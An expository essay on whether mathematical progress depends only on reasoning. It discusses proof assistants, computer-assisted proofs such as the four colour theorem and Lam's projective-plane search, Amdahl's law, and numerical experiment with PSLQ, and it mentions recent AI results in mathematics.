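# Is Mathematics Limited Only by Thought? Computation, Proof Checking and AI in Mathematical Research

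## What it would mean for mathematics to be limited only by thought

Mathematicians settle questions by proof, which at least in principle takes only reasoning, whereas a chemist who wants to know whether a compound is stable has to make it and wait. People therefore often describe mathematics as a science whose pace depends on thinking alone. This description has mattered more in practice since AI models began to prove research-level theorems, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. If mathematics needs only thinking, and machines can do large amounts of it, the subject should speed up about as fast as the machines do. Whether it does depends on how much mathematics also requires long calculations, the checking of arguments, and time for people to understand them.

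### Conjecture, proof and proof assistant

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe on some evidence but have not proved. Goldbach's conjecture, from a letter of 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for instance, 10 = 3 + 7). By 2014 computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, and number theorists have long felt sure of it. Yet the entry, last revised in August 2025, records no proof, and a computer can check only finitely many even numbers. Such confidence can be misplaced. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old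 Mathematical Idea*.

A proof derives a statement by logical steps from axioms, the statements that mathematicians accept as starting points. Published proofs mix ordinary language with symbols and usually leave out steps for a trained reader to fill in, so whether a new proof is accepted depends partly on its readers' judgement. Readers also want to understand why a theorem is true. A proof provides that understanding, according to the blog post *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), though a proof could in principle establish that a theorem is true while providing almost none.

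A formal proof leaves no gaps: its author writes it in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step. This is possible because logicians showed in the twentieth century that most if not all conventional methods of proof reduce to a small set of axioms and rules, as Avigad, de Moura and colleagues explain in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. A proof assistant is the software in which people write and check formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, has won a wider following than any other, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026); Rocq and Isabelle are older alternatives. The following theorem, adapted from the introductory notes of Delta Lab AI, is that a whole number times an even number is even:

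```
theorem even_times (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨m * k, by rw [hk, mul_add]⟩
```

The first line states that, for natural numbers m and n, if n is even (assumption h), then m × n is even. The second line uses h to get a number k with n = k + k. The third line gives m × k as the number whose double is m × n, and justifies this by replacing n with k + k and multiplying out. `mul_add` is the rule for multiplying out brackets, which somebody else has already proved. If the third line gave m instead of m × k, Lean would reject the proof.

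Even this short proof leaves out many small logical steps. Commands such as `rw`, known as tactics, are programs that work out the details and pass the full proof to the kernel, a small trusted part of Lean that, according to the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any incorrect proof it produces. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this arrangement to a certificate in cryptography, which anyone can check efficiently, however hard it was to produce.

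Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 describe a bug that would have let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, true or false. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug. The Lean manual recommends running several independent kernels on proofs from untrusted sources, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as untrusted. More kernels do not help with statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the informal one. People have to judge that, because if the library had defined "even" wrongly, the kernel would have correctly checked a theorem about some other property.

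Mathlib is the shared library on which most Lean proofs build. In August 2026 it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). Many of these entries are generated automatically, so the totals overstate how much mathematics people wrote by hand.

### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "limited only by thought" runs together at least three claims:

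1. The measurement claim: mathematics needs no measurement of the physical world.
2. The computation claim: mathematics needs no computation beyond what a reasoner does in its head.
3. The proportionality claim: more or faster reasoning yields proportionally more mathematics.

The measurement claim is close to true, though there are exceptions of a sort. The nineteenth-century Belgian physicist Plateau dipped wire frames into soap solution to see which surface of least area spans each frame, and from this he arrived at general principles about such surfaces. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls examples like this extremely rare, and the films suggested what was true without proving it. Thomas Tymoczko raised a more philosophical objection in 1979. He argued that knowledge based on a computer's proof is essentially empirical, because no human can survey the whole proof and so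 one trusts the machine much as one trusts an instrument. This seems to be a point about how people come to trust a result. A mathematician who takes a theorem on a colleague's word is in a similar position, and the reader of a very long handwritten proof relies on paper and memory. None of them has to wait for a physical experiment, which is what matters for the pace of the subject.

The computation claim is much harder to defend. The four colour problem asks whether four colours always suffice to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Answering it requires no survey of real countries, but it has required computers. Heinrich Heesch developed computer methods for such proofs in the 1960s and 1970s, but could not get enough supercomputer time to pursue the problem, according to the website experimentalmath.info. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer when they proved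 the theorem in 1976. The proportionality claim fails here as well. If Heesch had reasoned ten times as fast, he would still have been short of machine time, unless he had used the extra speed to find an argument that needed less calculation.

Such arguments do turn up, and they replace a very large amount of computation. For example, let p(n) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, so that p(5) = 7. Percy MacMahon worked out p(200), which is about four trillion, at the beginning of the twentieth century. Bailey and Borwein (2015), in *Experimental computation as an ontological game changer*, report that computing p(200) naively on a laptop took 20 minutes in 1991 and 0.17 seconds in 2010. Better machines and software had made the calculation roughly 7,000 times faster, though they warn against reading too much into such timings. In 2014 the naive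 method still took 40.7 seconds to compute p(2000). But in 2008 Richard Crandall had already computed p(1,000,000,000) in three seconds on his laptop, using a formula that goes back to G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Bailey and Borwein wonder whether Hardy and Ramanujan would have found their formula if they had owned powerful computers.

A defender of the computation claim could say that every long calculation is a sign of a missing idea, and that someone clever enough could find a short proof of the four colour theorem. Such a proof may exist, but it does not help anyone working today because nobody has found it. Whether some theorems have no short proof is a question for logic.

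An AI model's reasoning is itself a calculation on chips, so thinking and computing are harder to separate for models. The useful distinction is between the text a model produces as it reasons, which researchers count in tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one), and the programs it runs separately. A model that proves a theorem without running any program satisfies the computation claim in the sense intended here, even if it used a great deal of electricity.

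### Exploring, calculating and checking

Mathematicians use computers in three quite different ways, and a shortage of computing hurts each of them differently.

In what Bailey and Borwein call experimental mathematics, mathematicians use the computer as a "laboratory" to look for patterns, draw pictures, refute false conjectures and decide whether a statement is worth trying to prove. In one case, Bailey and Borwein wanted to use a published formula for an infinite sum and computed both sides first. The left side came to about −0.873 and the right side to about 2.509, so the printed formula was wrong. They then calculated each term to 500 digits and ran an algorithm that searches for whole-number relations between numbers, which showed that a coefficient of 151 had been miscopied as 51. Agreement to 500 digits is excellent evidence for the corrected formula, but it is not a proof.

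Mathematicians also use computers to calculate inside proofs, as Appel and Haken did. The computer's output is then a step in the argument, so if it is wrong, the theorem is unproved. Avigad and colleagues note that verifying such a theorem requires verifying that the computation does what it is supposed to do.

Computers also check proofs. The kernel of a proof assistant goes through an argument that a person or a model has already found. Checking can get mixed up with calculating, as a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows. (The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.) Lean lets a proof run a calculation in compiled code, which can be much faster than the kernel's own evaluation, and accept the answer as an extra axiom. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm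 Trail of Bits describes finding a text-slicing function whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. For one byte at an astronomically distant position, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and a contradiction implies anything, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" showed the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The shortcut exists because careful evaluation is slow, so a shortage of computing time can tempt people to trust more than they need to.

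All three uses need machines, electricity and running time, though sometimes only in small amounts. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* measures how long different checkers take to go through the whole of Mathlib, a file of 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines. The checker nano-lean took 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes of memory, while kefir-wasm took more than seven minutes to reach the same result. A checker can therefore go through years of work by hundreds of people in minutes. Exploration and calculation can always use more computing, because there is always a larger bound to test or a finer case analysis to run. Bailey and Borwein estimate that many operations became a million to ten million times faster over their three decades of computational work, an increase that came from faster chips, parallel clusters and better networks rather than from harder thinking about theorems.

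### How a slow step limits the gain

The proportionality claim can fail even where computing is plentiful. In 2000 the publisher Faber and Faber offered a million dollars for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture within two years, and no proof came. The Fields medallist Alan Baker said that year that progress was unlikely without a big breakthrough, and that none was on the horizon. A prize doesn't measure how much thought goes into a problem, so the episode proves little by itself, but it illustrates how extra effort can produce nothing until someone has the right idea.

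There is also a purely arithmetical reason for doubt. Research consists of several steps, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as they were. Suppose that a share p of the work becomes k times faster while the rest stays the same. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) + p/k, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 to find a proof and 10 to check it and explain it to others. Then p = 0.9, and if AI makes the search 100 times faster (k = 100), the 90 days shrink to 0.9. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even an instantaneous search would make it only 10 times faster. Checking and explaining are now the bottleneck, taking up 92% of the project. Halving the time they take would shorten the project to 5.9 days, making it about 17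 times faster than it was originally, which is more than any further improvement in the search could achieve.

The formula is simple and can mislead. It assumes that the steps follow one another and that people go on doing the same mix of work. Mathematicians with a very fast search would probably attempt different problems, or many at once. The formula also assumes that the slow share stays slow, but proof assistants already reduce the repeated manual checking that used to fall to authors and referees, and AI might in time help with explanation too. No one knows p for mathematics as a whole. Still, the formula implies that anyone who expects proportional returns has to show that the part of the work that does not speed up is very small. With k = 100, a p of 0.99 gives a speed-up of about 50, and a p of 0.5 gives less than 2.

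### Mathematics as a test case

People who study how fast AI might advance pay attention to mathematics because it removes many of the usual complications. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, call it a premier testbed for general reasoning because of its rigour. A model's proof is either valid or not, and a program can often check it. Research doesn't have to wait for cell cultures to grow or telescopes to be built, so if AI models reason faster and better, the effect should appear early in mathematics. Mathematics is therefore something like a best case. If progress there falls well short of the growth in machine reasoning, it would be surprising if laboratory sciences did better by reasoning alone. Rapid progress would be harder to interpret, because it would not show how much of biology, engineering or AI research itself resembles mathematics.

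Several kinds of evidence bear on the computation and proportionality claims. Histories of famous proofs show where mathematicians were waiting for an idea and where they were waiting for a machine. Numerical experiments and searches of mathematical databases show how often computing supplied a pattern that somebody later proved, while computer proofs about differential equations show what happens when calculation is part of the proof itself. Theorems about undecidability and the length of proofs set limits that cleverness cannot remove. Training experiments and controlled tests measure how many more problems AI models solve when they get more computing, and records of open problems, along with the costs of the largest AI results of 2026, test whether those gains carry over to research. Formalization projects show how long checking takes. The evidence on human understanding is weaker, since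 it consists mostly of surveys and mathematicians' testimony.

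## Calculation and concepts in famous twentieth-century proofs

Mathematicians may wait a long time for a proof because nobody has had the right idea, because no machine can finish the calculation, or because the argument takes more work than anyone is willing to do. All three delayed the proof of the four colour theorem, whose history is unusually well documented.

### The four colour theorem

Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. The strategy that eventually worked goes back to a wrong proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and tried to show that it cannot exist. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains the two ideas this requires. An unavoidable set is a list of arrangements of countries, called configurations, at least one of which occurs in every map. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring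 of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours outside it. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain a reducible configuration, because the map without that configuration is smaller and so can be coloured with four colours, and this colouring could then be extended to the whole map. So an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem.

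Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. The first three are reducible, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the argument for the pentagon. Later mathematicians therefore had to replace the pentagon with larger configurations and prove, for each new set, that no map avoids it.

Heinrich Heesch's method for doing this, called discharging, is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose that every country has at least five sides and that exactly three countries meet at each corner. Paul Wernicke proved in 1904 that such a map must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. In a discharging proof, each country with k sides starts with a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula for maps implies that the charges add up to 12. Suppose that neither of Wernicke's configurations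 occurs, so that every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven sides. Each pentagon now gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which leaves it with 0. A heptagon would need six pentagons around it to rise above 0, but two of those six would have to touch, which we have ruled out. Larger countries start further below 0 and cannot receive enough to rise above it. So no country has a positive charge, which is a contradiction because the total is still 12.

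Testing whether a configuration is reducible is a calculation that goes through every colouring of the ring of countries around it. George Birkhoff's "diamond" of four pentagons, from 1913, has a ring of six countries with 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, and a ring of 18 has more than 16 million.

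Wolfgang Haken, as a student in Kiel, heard Heesch lecture on the four-colour problem in 1948. He remembered Heesch estimating that there were about 10,000 configurations to check, of which 500 were done, at about one a day. At that rate the rest would have taken 26 years, and the larger ones were impractical to check by hand. In 1965 a schoolteacher, Karl Dürre, got a reducibility program running on the computer at Hanover. Some configurations with rings of 13 took between 16 and 61 hours each, and Heesch and Dürre estimated that the whole job might need 50,000 hours.

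Haken reduced the amount of computing needed by thinking about the other half of the problem, the discharging rules. In 1970 Heesch's latest discharging scheme left about 8,900 configurations, some with rings of 18. Each extra country in the ring multiplied the running time by about four, so Haken and Kenneth Appel estimated that a thousand rings of 18 could take eleven years on a fast computer. Haken stopped collecting reducible configurations and instead changed the rules so that the unavoidable set would contain only configurations that were likely to be reducible. Appel wrote programs that showed where each version of the rules went wrong. They eventually needed no ring larger than 14. Removing four countries from the largest rings made them about 256 times faster to check, a gain that would take 16 years if computers doubled in speed every two years.

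The final version had 487 discharging rules. Appel, Haken and Haken's daughter Dorothea spent months checking about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while computers tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours. The first list had 1,936 configurations and the published one 1,482. Appel and Haken estimated that a powerful new machine, which the University of Illinois bought in March 1976, saved them two years. Lack of confidence also caused some of the earlier delay. The blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) argues that one of Appel and Haken's great achievements was to believe that the known strategy would work, when conventional wisdom held that it could never cover maps of every size.

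The previous section left open whether a long calculation is merely the sign of a missing idea. A map constructed by Edward Moore gives a partial answer for this strategy. It contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or less, so any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include a ring of at least 12, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that a proof along these lines without computers is almost certainly unattainable. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas got down to 633 configurations and 32 rules. The calculation grew again in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), by Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, which uses more than 8,200 configurations and a case analysis covering over 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods. Their programs group the neighbourhoods so that the analysis finishes in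 a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. They wanted to prove a stronger theorem, that reducible configurations (or certain short cycles, which serve the same purpose) occur almost everywhere in a map and not just once. This gives them a much faster method of colouring. They note, however, that every correct proof so far uses a computer, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) says that mathematicians keep returning to the theorem because they remain dissatisfied.

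### Projective planes and sphere packing

Clement Lam's problem needed less manual work and even more machine time. A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. It has order n if each line has n + 1 points. Mathematicians have known since 1906 how to build a plane of order n whenever n is a power of a prime, and a theorem of 1949 rules out order 6. That theorem does not apply to order 10 because 10 is a sum of two squares (1 + 9). A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines.

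Listing all the possibilities directly was out of the question. The idea that made the problem manageable came from coding theory, the mathematics of error correction, as Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, recounts. Write the plane as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, putting 1 where the point lies on the line and 0 elsewhere. Then form every possible sum of rows, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Let wₖ be the number of results that contain exactly k ones. Edward Assmus and Harold Mattson showed that in any plane of order 10

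w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

So if the plane exists, w₁₂, w₁₅, w₁₆ and w₁₉ cannot all be 0. A program can test each of these numbers, because a result with so few ones fixes much of the table and the program can try to fill in the rest. Lam and his colleagues ran the search for w₁₂ for 183 days on a VAX 11/780 and found nothing. The last case, w₁₉, took about two years on a VAX and three months on a Cray supercomputer. By the end of 1988 the searches had shown that all four numbers are 0, so the plane does not exist.

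The coding theory was in place by about 1970, and most of the remaining delay went into writing and running the programs. The calculation also settled whether the known necessary conditions for objects of this kind, which include the 1949 theorem, are sufficient. Mathematicians had hoped they might be, and Lam (1991) wrote in *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10* that his result "shattered" the hope. But he called it only an experimental result, because it is hard to write fast code without bugs. His caution was reasonable, since a re-run in 2011 found discrepancies in his figures, and when Bright and his colleagues later translated the problem into logic, their solver found a partial plane that the 2011 check had supposedly excluded. All the searches gave the same final result, that no complete plane exists.

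The Kepler conjecture concerns a continuum of possible arrangements, so mathematicians needed an idea before they could compute anything. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that equal spheres can fill no more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%, which is the density of a greengrocer's pile of oranges. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth showed how to reduce this to a finite problem about the spheres near a given one, and he later suggested that a computer might solve it. Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. Hales scored every local cluster of spheres in such a way that a denser packing would need a cluster with an impossibly high score. To rule this out, he sorted the potentially high-scoring clusters into about 5,000 types and bounded their scores by solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. Faster computers helped, but Hales also spent years adjusting the scoring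 so that 1990s computers could handle the calculations.

Sphere packing also shows that whether a problem has a short proof does not depend on how much effort mathematicians put into it. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska settled the eight-dimensional version in 23 pages by constructing a function of a kind that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown would be enough. Her proof does not carry over to three dimensions, where the Cohn–Elkies method gives a bound too weak to prove the Kepler conjecture. That conjecture may still have a conceptual proof.

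### Deligne and Wiles

Proving the Weil conjectures required no comparable calculation. These concern the number of solutions that polynomial equations have in finite number systems, such as arithmetic modulo a prime. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1, for example, has 8 solutions modulo 5, or 9 with the "point at infinity" that geometers add. For equations of this type modulo p, the count including this point always lies within 2√p of p + 1, and here 9 is within 4.5 of 6. In 1949 André Weil conjectured, among other things, a generalisation of this bound to equations in any number of variables, having worked out examples that supported it. Computers could have supplied more examples, but examples alone could not prove the conjecture, because it covers infinitely many equations.

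Weil had noticed that his conjectures would follow if finite number systems had something like cohomology, a way of measuring the holes in a geometric shape, but he had no such theory. Jean-Pierre Serre brought the necessary tools from topology into algebraic geometry in 1955. From the late 1950s, Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt the subject on more general objects called schemes, and in the early 1960s he and Michael Artin developed étale cohomology, which does what Weil wanted. This was enough to prove all the conjectures except the generalised bound. Pierre Deligne proved that in 1973, partly by adapting a method that Robert Rankin had used on modular forms in 1939. Deligne's paper is about 30 pages long, but he estimated that it rests on some 2,000 pages of background. Rankin's method had been in print for 34 years, so the delay in using it came from nobody seeing that it was relevant.

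Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has an even clearer order of dependence. The proof is about elliptic curves, which are equations like the one above. A curve is modular if its numbers of solutions modulo each prime match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The ideas Wiles needed appeared as follows.

| Idea | When | Its part in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| All elliptic curves are modular (conjecture) | Taniyama 1955, later Shimura and Weil | The statement to prove, for a large class of curves |
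| A first case of modularity | Langlands and Tunnell, about 1980 | The starting point |
| A solution to Fermat's equation would give a very odd elliptic curve | Frey, mid-1980s | Connects Fermat with elliptic curves |
| Frey's curve cannot be modular | Serre's conjecture, proved by Ribet in 1986 | Makes modularity enough to prove Fermat |
| Deformations of Galois representations | Mazur, late 1980s | Extends the first case to whole families of curves |

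Wiles started work on Fermat's Last Theorem when he heard of Ribet's result in 1986, announced a proof in June 1993, and repaired a serious gap in it with Richard Taylor in September 1994. By 1993 other mathematicians had used computers to confirm the theorem for every exponent up to four million, but Wiles did not use these computations.

Both cases fit the idea that thought limits mathematics, but they fit less well with the idea that progress is proportional to the amount of thought. A thousand more people working on Fermat's equation in 1950 would not have known that elliptic curves mattered, and much of the theory they needed came from people working on other problems. Faster thinkers could have shortened each step, but extra thinkers working in parallel would have helped only if they happened to be building the right theory, which nobody could have identified in advance.

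### Ten thousand pages of group theory

The classification of finite simple groups is the main example of a proof that depended on labour. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller pieces, much as primes do not factor. The theorem lists them all, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof fills well over 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles, most of them published between 1955 and 2004. It contains important ideas, beginning with Walter Feit and John Thompson's 255-page proof in 1963 that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. But after Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for completing the classification in 1972, the plan was largely known and many people could work on separate parts of it.

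Of these histories, progress on the classification of finite simple groups came closest to being proportional to the number of people working on it, since more group theorists would probably have finished sooner. Even so, the part of the plan concerning quasithin groups stayed incomplete for about twenty years after Gorenstein announced that the classification was finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. Few people were qualified to write it, and the work promised less recognition than a new theorem.

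### Is a computer-assisted proof knowledge by reason alone?

Appel and Haken's proof also started an argument about whether mathematics had stopped being a product of pure reason. Tymoczko's objection that such knowledge is essentially empirical comes from *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), where the full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians know that the four colour theorem is true, and they know it through Appel and Haken's work.
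2. A traditional proof is surveyable: a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. This is what makes the resulting knowledge a priori, or independent of experience.
3. No human has surveyed the reducibility calculations, and none could.
4. People's reason for believing that part is that a machine reported success, and their trust in the machine rests on evidence about hardware and programs.
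5. So the theorem is known partly from experience, and accepting it changes the idea of proof.

Tymoczko illustrated the fourth step with a story about Martian mathematicians who come to accept any result that a genius called Simon vouches for, even when the proof is too long for them to follow. "Simon says" becomes a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, although there is better evidence that computers are reliable.

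Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), rejected the second premise as an account of what a proof is. On his view, an argument is a proof if its steps are correct, and surveying is just how people find out whether they are. Computers give mathematicians a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. This answers the claim that the concept has changed, but it is a weaker reply to the fourth premise, since one can still ask what kind of evidence the new way of checking provides.

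Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) accepted that the evidence is partly empirical but denied that this is new. Anyone who relies on a calculation, even a sum on paper, assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that the person or machine carried them out without error, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. At least the last two assumptions are about events in the world. If they make the four colour theorem empirical, they make much of ordinary mathematics empirical too. Tymoczko could answer that a person can redo a short sum, but the second attempt could also contain an error.

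Tyler Burge, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), denied that knowledge is empirical just because it relies on a machine. He distinguished what makes knowledge possible from what justifies it. A reader needs eyes to read a proof, but facts about eyes are not premises of the proof. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, without first gathering evidence, unless they have reason for doubt. He thought this entitlement can extend to computers, which embody the reasoning of their makers. But reasons for doubt are common. Someone who has heard about the errors in the searches for Lam's plane will want to know who re-ran the program and on what, and those are empirical questions. Swart (1980), who had himself come close to proving the four colour theorem, also held that mathematical truths are a priori however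 people arrive at them, but proposed a category between conjecture and theorem.

Much of this depends on whether "a priori" describes the theorem, the argument, or a particular person's grounds for believing it. The worry about machines also seems a little misplaced for the four-color theorem, which prompted it. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, reported in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified even the supposedly hand-checkable part of Appel and Haken's proof in full. Ulrich Schmidt had checked about 40% of the discharging part in the year allowed for his master's thesis. Thomas and his colleagues gave up trying to verify the proof and wrote their own, which relied more on a computer. He conceded that one takes the compiler and hardware on faith, but judged a consistent machine error far less likely than a human slip over the same number of cases.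 Georges Gonthier later checked their version with a proof assistant. This did not answer Ian Stewart's complaint that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true, so that it looks like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

### Using the histories as evidence

These proofs are famous partly because somebody finally found them after a long effort. Problems settled by an afternoon's computing do not become famous, and problems that still need an idea or a machine have no proof to study. We therefore cannot use a count of famous proofs to estimate what share of mathematics depends on calculation. We can also easily mistake a feature of the first proof for a feature of the theorem. If somebody had found a two-page proof of the four colour theorem in 1990, people would now say that Appel and Haken needed 1,200 hours of computer time because they were missing an idea.

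The four colour problem offers a rough substitute for the impossible experiment of giving mathematicians in the 1950s the computers of 1976, because several people were close to solving it at once. Frank Allaire, who had better reducibility methods than Appel and Haken, expected to finish within months. Walter Stromquist, a doctoral student at Harvard, seemed likely to finish within a year. The problem had been open for more than a century, so something these groups had in common had probably just become available. Cheap computing is an obvious candidate. Another is Heesch's 1969 book, which put discharging and his work on reducibility into print for the first time, and the dates fit either explanation.

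## Patterns found by numerical experiment and how they fared

Appel, Haken and Lam used computers to carry out proofs they had already planned. Mathematicians also compute without a plan for a proof, to find out what might be true. In such a numerical experiment, a mathematician calculates a quantity in many cases, looks for a pattern, and states it precisely enough that a single further case could refute it. The mathematician then tests the pattern on cases that were not used to find it. If it still holds, the mathematician may publish it as a conjecture and look for a proof.

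In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya went through these steps by hand, as the philosopher Alan Baker recounts in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024). Pólya counted the prime factors of each whole number, including repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd count (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and five an even count. For every n from 2 to 100, he found that at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd count. He checked up to 1,500 without finding an exception and conjectured that there is none. The conjecture is false, but the first exception is far larger than any number he could have reached by hand.

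### Searching for relations between constants

PSLQ, which the mathematician and sculptor Helaman Ferguson developed, is the algorithm that exposed the miscopied coefficient of 151 in Bailey and Borwein's formula. Its input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, calculated to many digits. Its output is a list of whole numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, not all zero, such that

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = 0

to within the available precision. If it finds no such list, it gives a lower bound on how large the coefficients of any relation would have to be. For example, given 1, the golden ratio 1.618… and its square 2.618…, it would return 1, 1 and −1, because the square of the golden ratio is exactly 1 more than the golden ratio.

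The algorithm repeatedly replaces the numbers with smaller whole-number combinations of them. When it reaches a real relation, the smallest combination suddenly drops to about the size of the rounding error. Bailey and Borwein (2020) write in *PSLQ* that the relation is nearly always genuine if this drop spans at least 20 orders of magnitude. They add that finding a relation between n numbers with coefficients of up to d digits requires a precision of at least n × d digits.

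Counting the possible coincidences shows why. Suppose there are three constants, each with an integer coefficient from −999 to 999. Each coefficient can take 1,999 values, so there are about 8 billion combinations. If we know the constants to only a few digits, many of these combinations will appear to equal zero by accident. If we know them to 50 digits, and the sums behave like random numbers, each has at most about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of vanishing to that precision. The chance that any of the 8 billion does is about 8 × 10⁹ / 10⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁰.

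That figure holds only if the sums behave like random numbers, and mathematical constants don't always do so. The integral from 0 to infinity of cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · … differs from π/8, but by less than 10⁻⁴². This near miss has a mathematical explanation, so the odds of a chance match don't apply to it. Calculating a few more digits would have exposed the difference.

PSLQ's best-known discovery is a formula for π. Mathematicians had long assumed that anyone who wanted a distant digit of π had to compute all the earlier ones. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe noticed that this is not true of log 2, because

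log 2 = 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 2²) + 1/(3 × 2³) + ….

Multiplying by 2ᵈ moves the binary point d places to the right. To read the digits that follow, one needs only the fractional part of each term, which a computer can find quickly without handling enormous numbers. They wondered whether π had a similar formula. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2011), in *The Computation of Previously Inaccessible Digits of π² and Catalan's Constant*, describe how the search went. The three collected constants that already had series of this shape, added π to the list, and ran PSLQ in the hope of a relation that included π. After several months of false starts they obtained

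π = 4F + 2 arctan(1/2) − log 5,

where F is a value of a hypergeometric function, about 0.9559. Writing each part as a series gives the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula, in which k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × (4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)).

The term for k = 0 is 3.1333, and the first three terms add up to 3.14159. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996) used the formula to compute the ten billionth digit of π in base 16 on otherwise idle workstations. In *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, they prove the formula in a few lines of calculus and remark that the proof "entirely conceals the route to discovery". Mathematicians could have proved it centuries earlier if anyone had thought to write it down. The hard part was finding the formula, which took a good question, a well-chosen list and a fast algorithm.

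They also used PSLQ to rule out similar formulas, with coefficients up to a very large bound, in bases up to 128 other than 16. This suggested there might be no base-10 version. In 2004, Jonathan Borwein, David Borwein and Will Galway proved that formulas of a closely related type exist only in bases that are powers of 2.

Bailey and Borwein computed a five-dimensional integral from mathematical physics to 250 digits on 1,024 processors, then found a formula for it. The formula matched the computed value at least 180 orders of magnitude beyond what chance would explain, but they still had no proof in 2020.

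### The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture

In the late 1950s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer to study a much less clearly defined question about elliptic curves, which came up earlier in connection with Fermat's Last Theorem. They studied the rational points on these curves, which are the solutions of a curve's equation in which x and y are both fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve in a third, so a few points can generate many. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate infinitely many others. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points.

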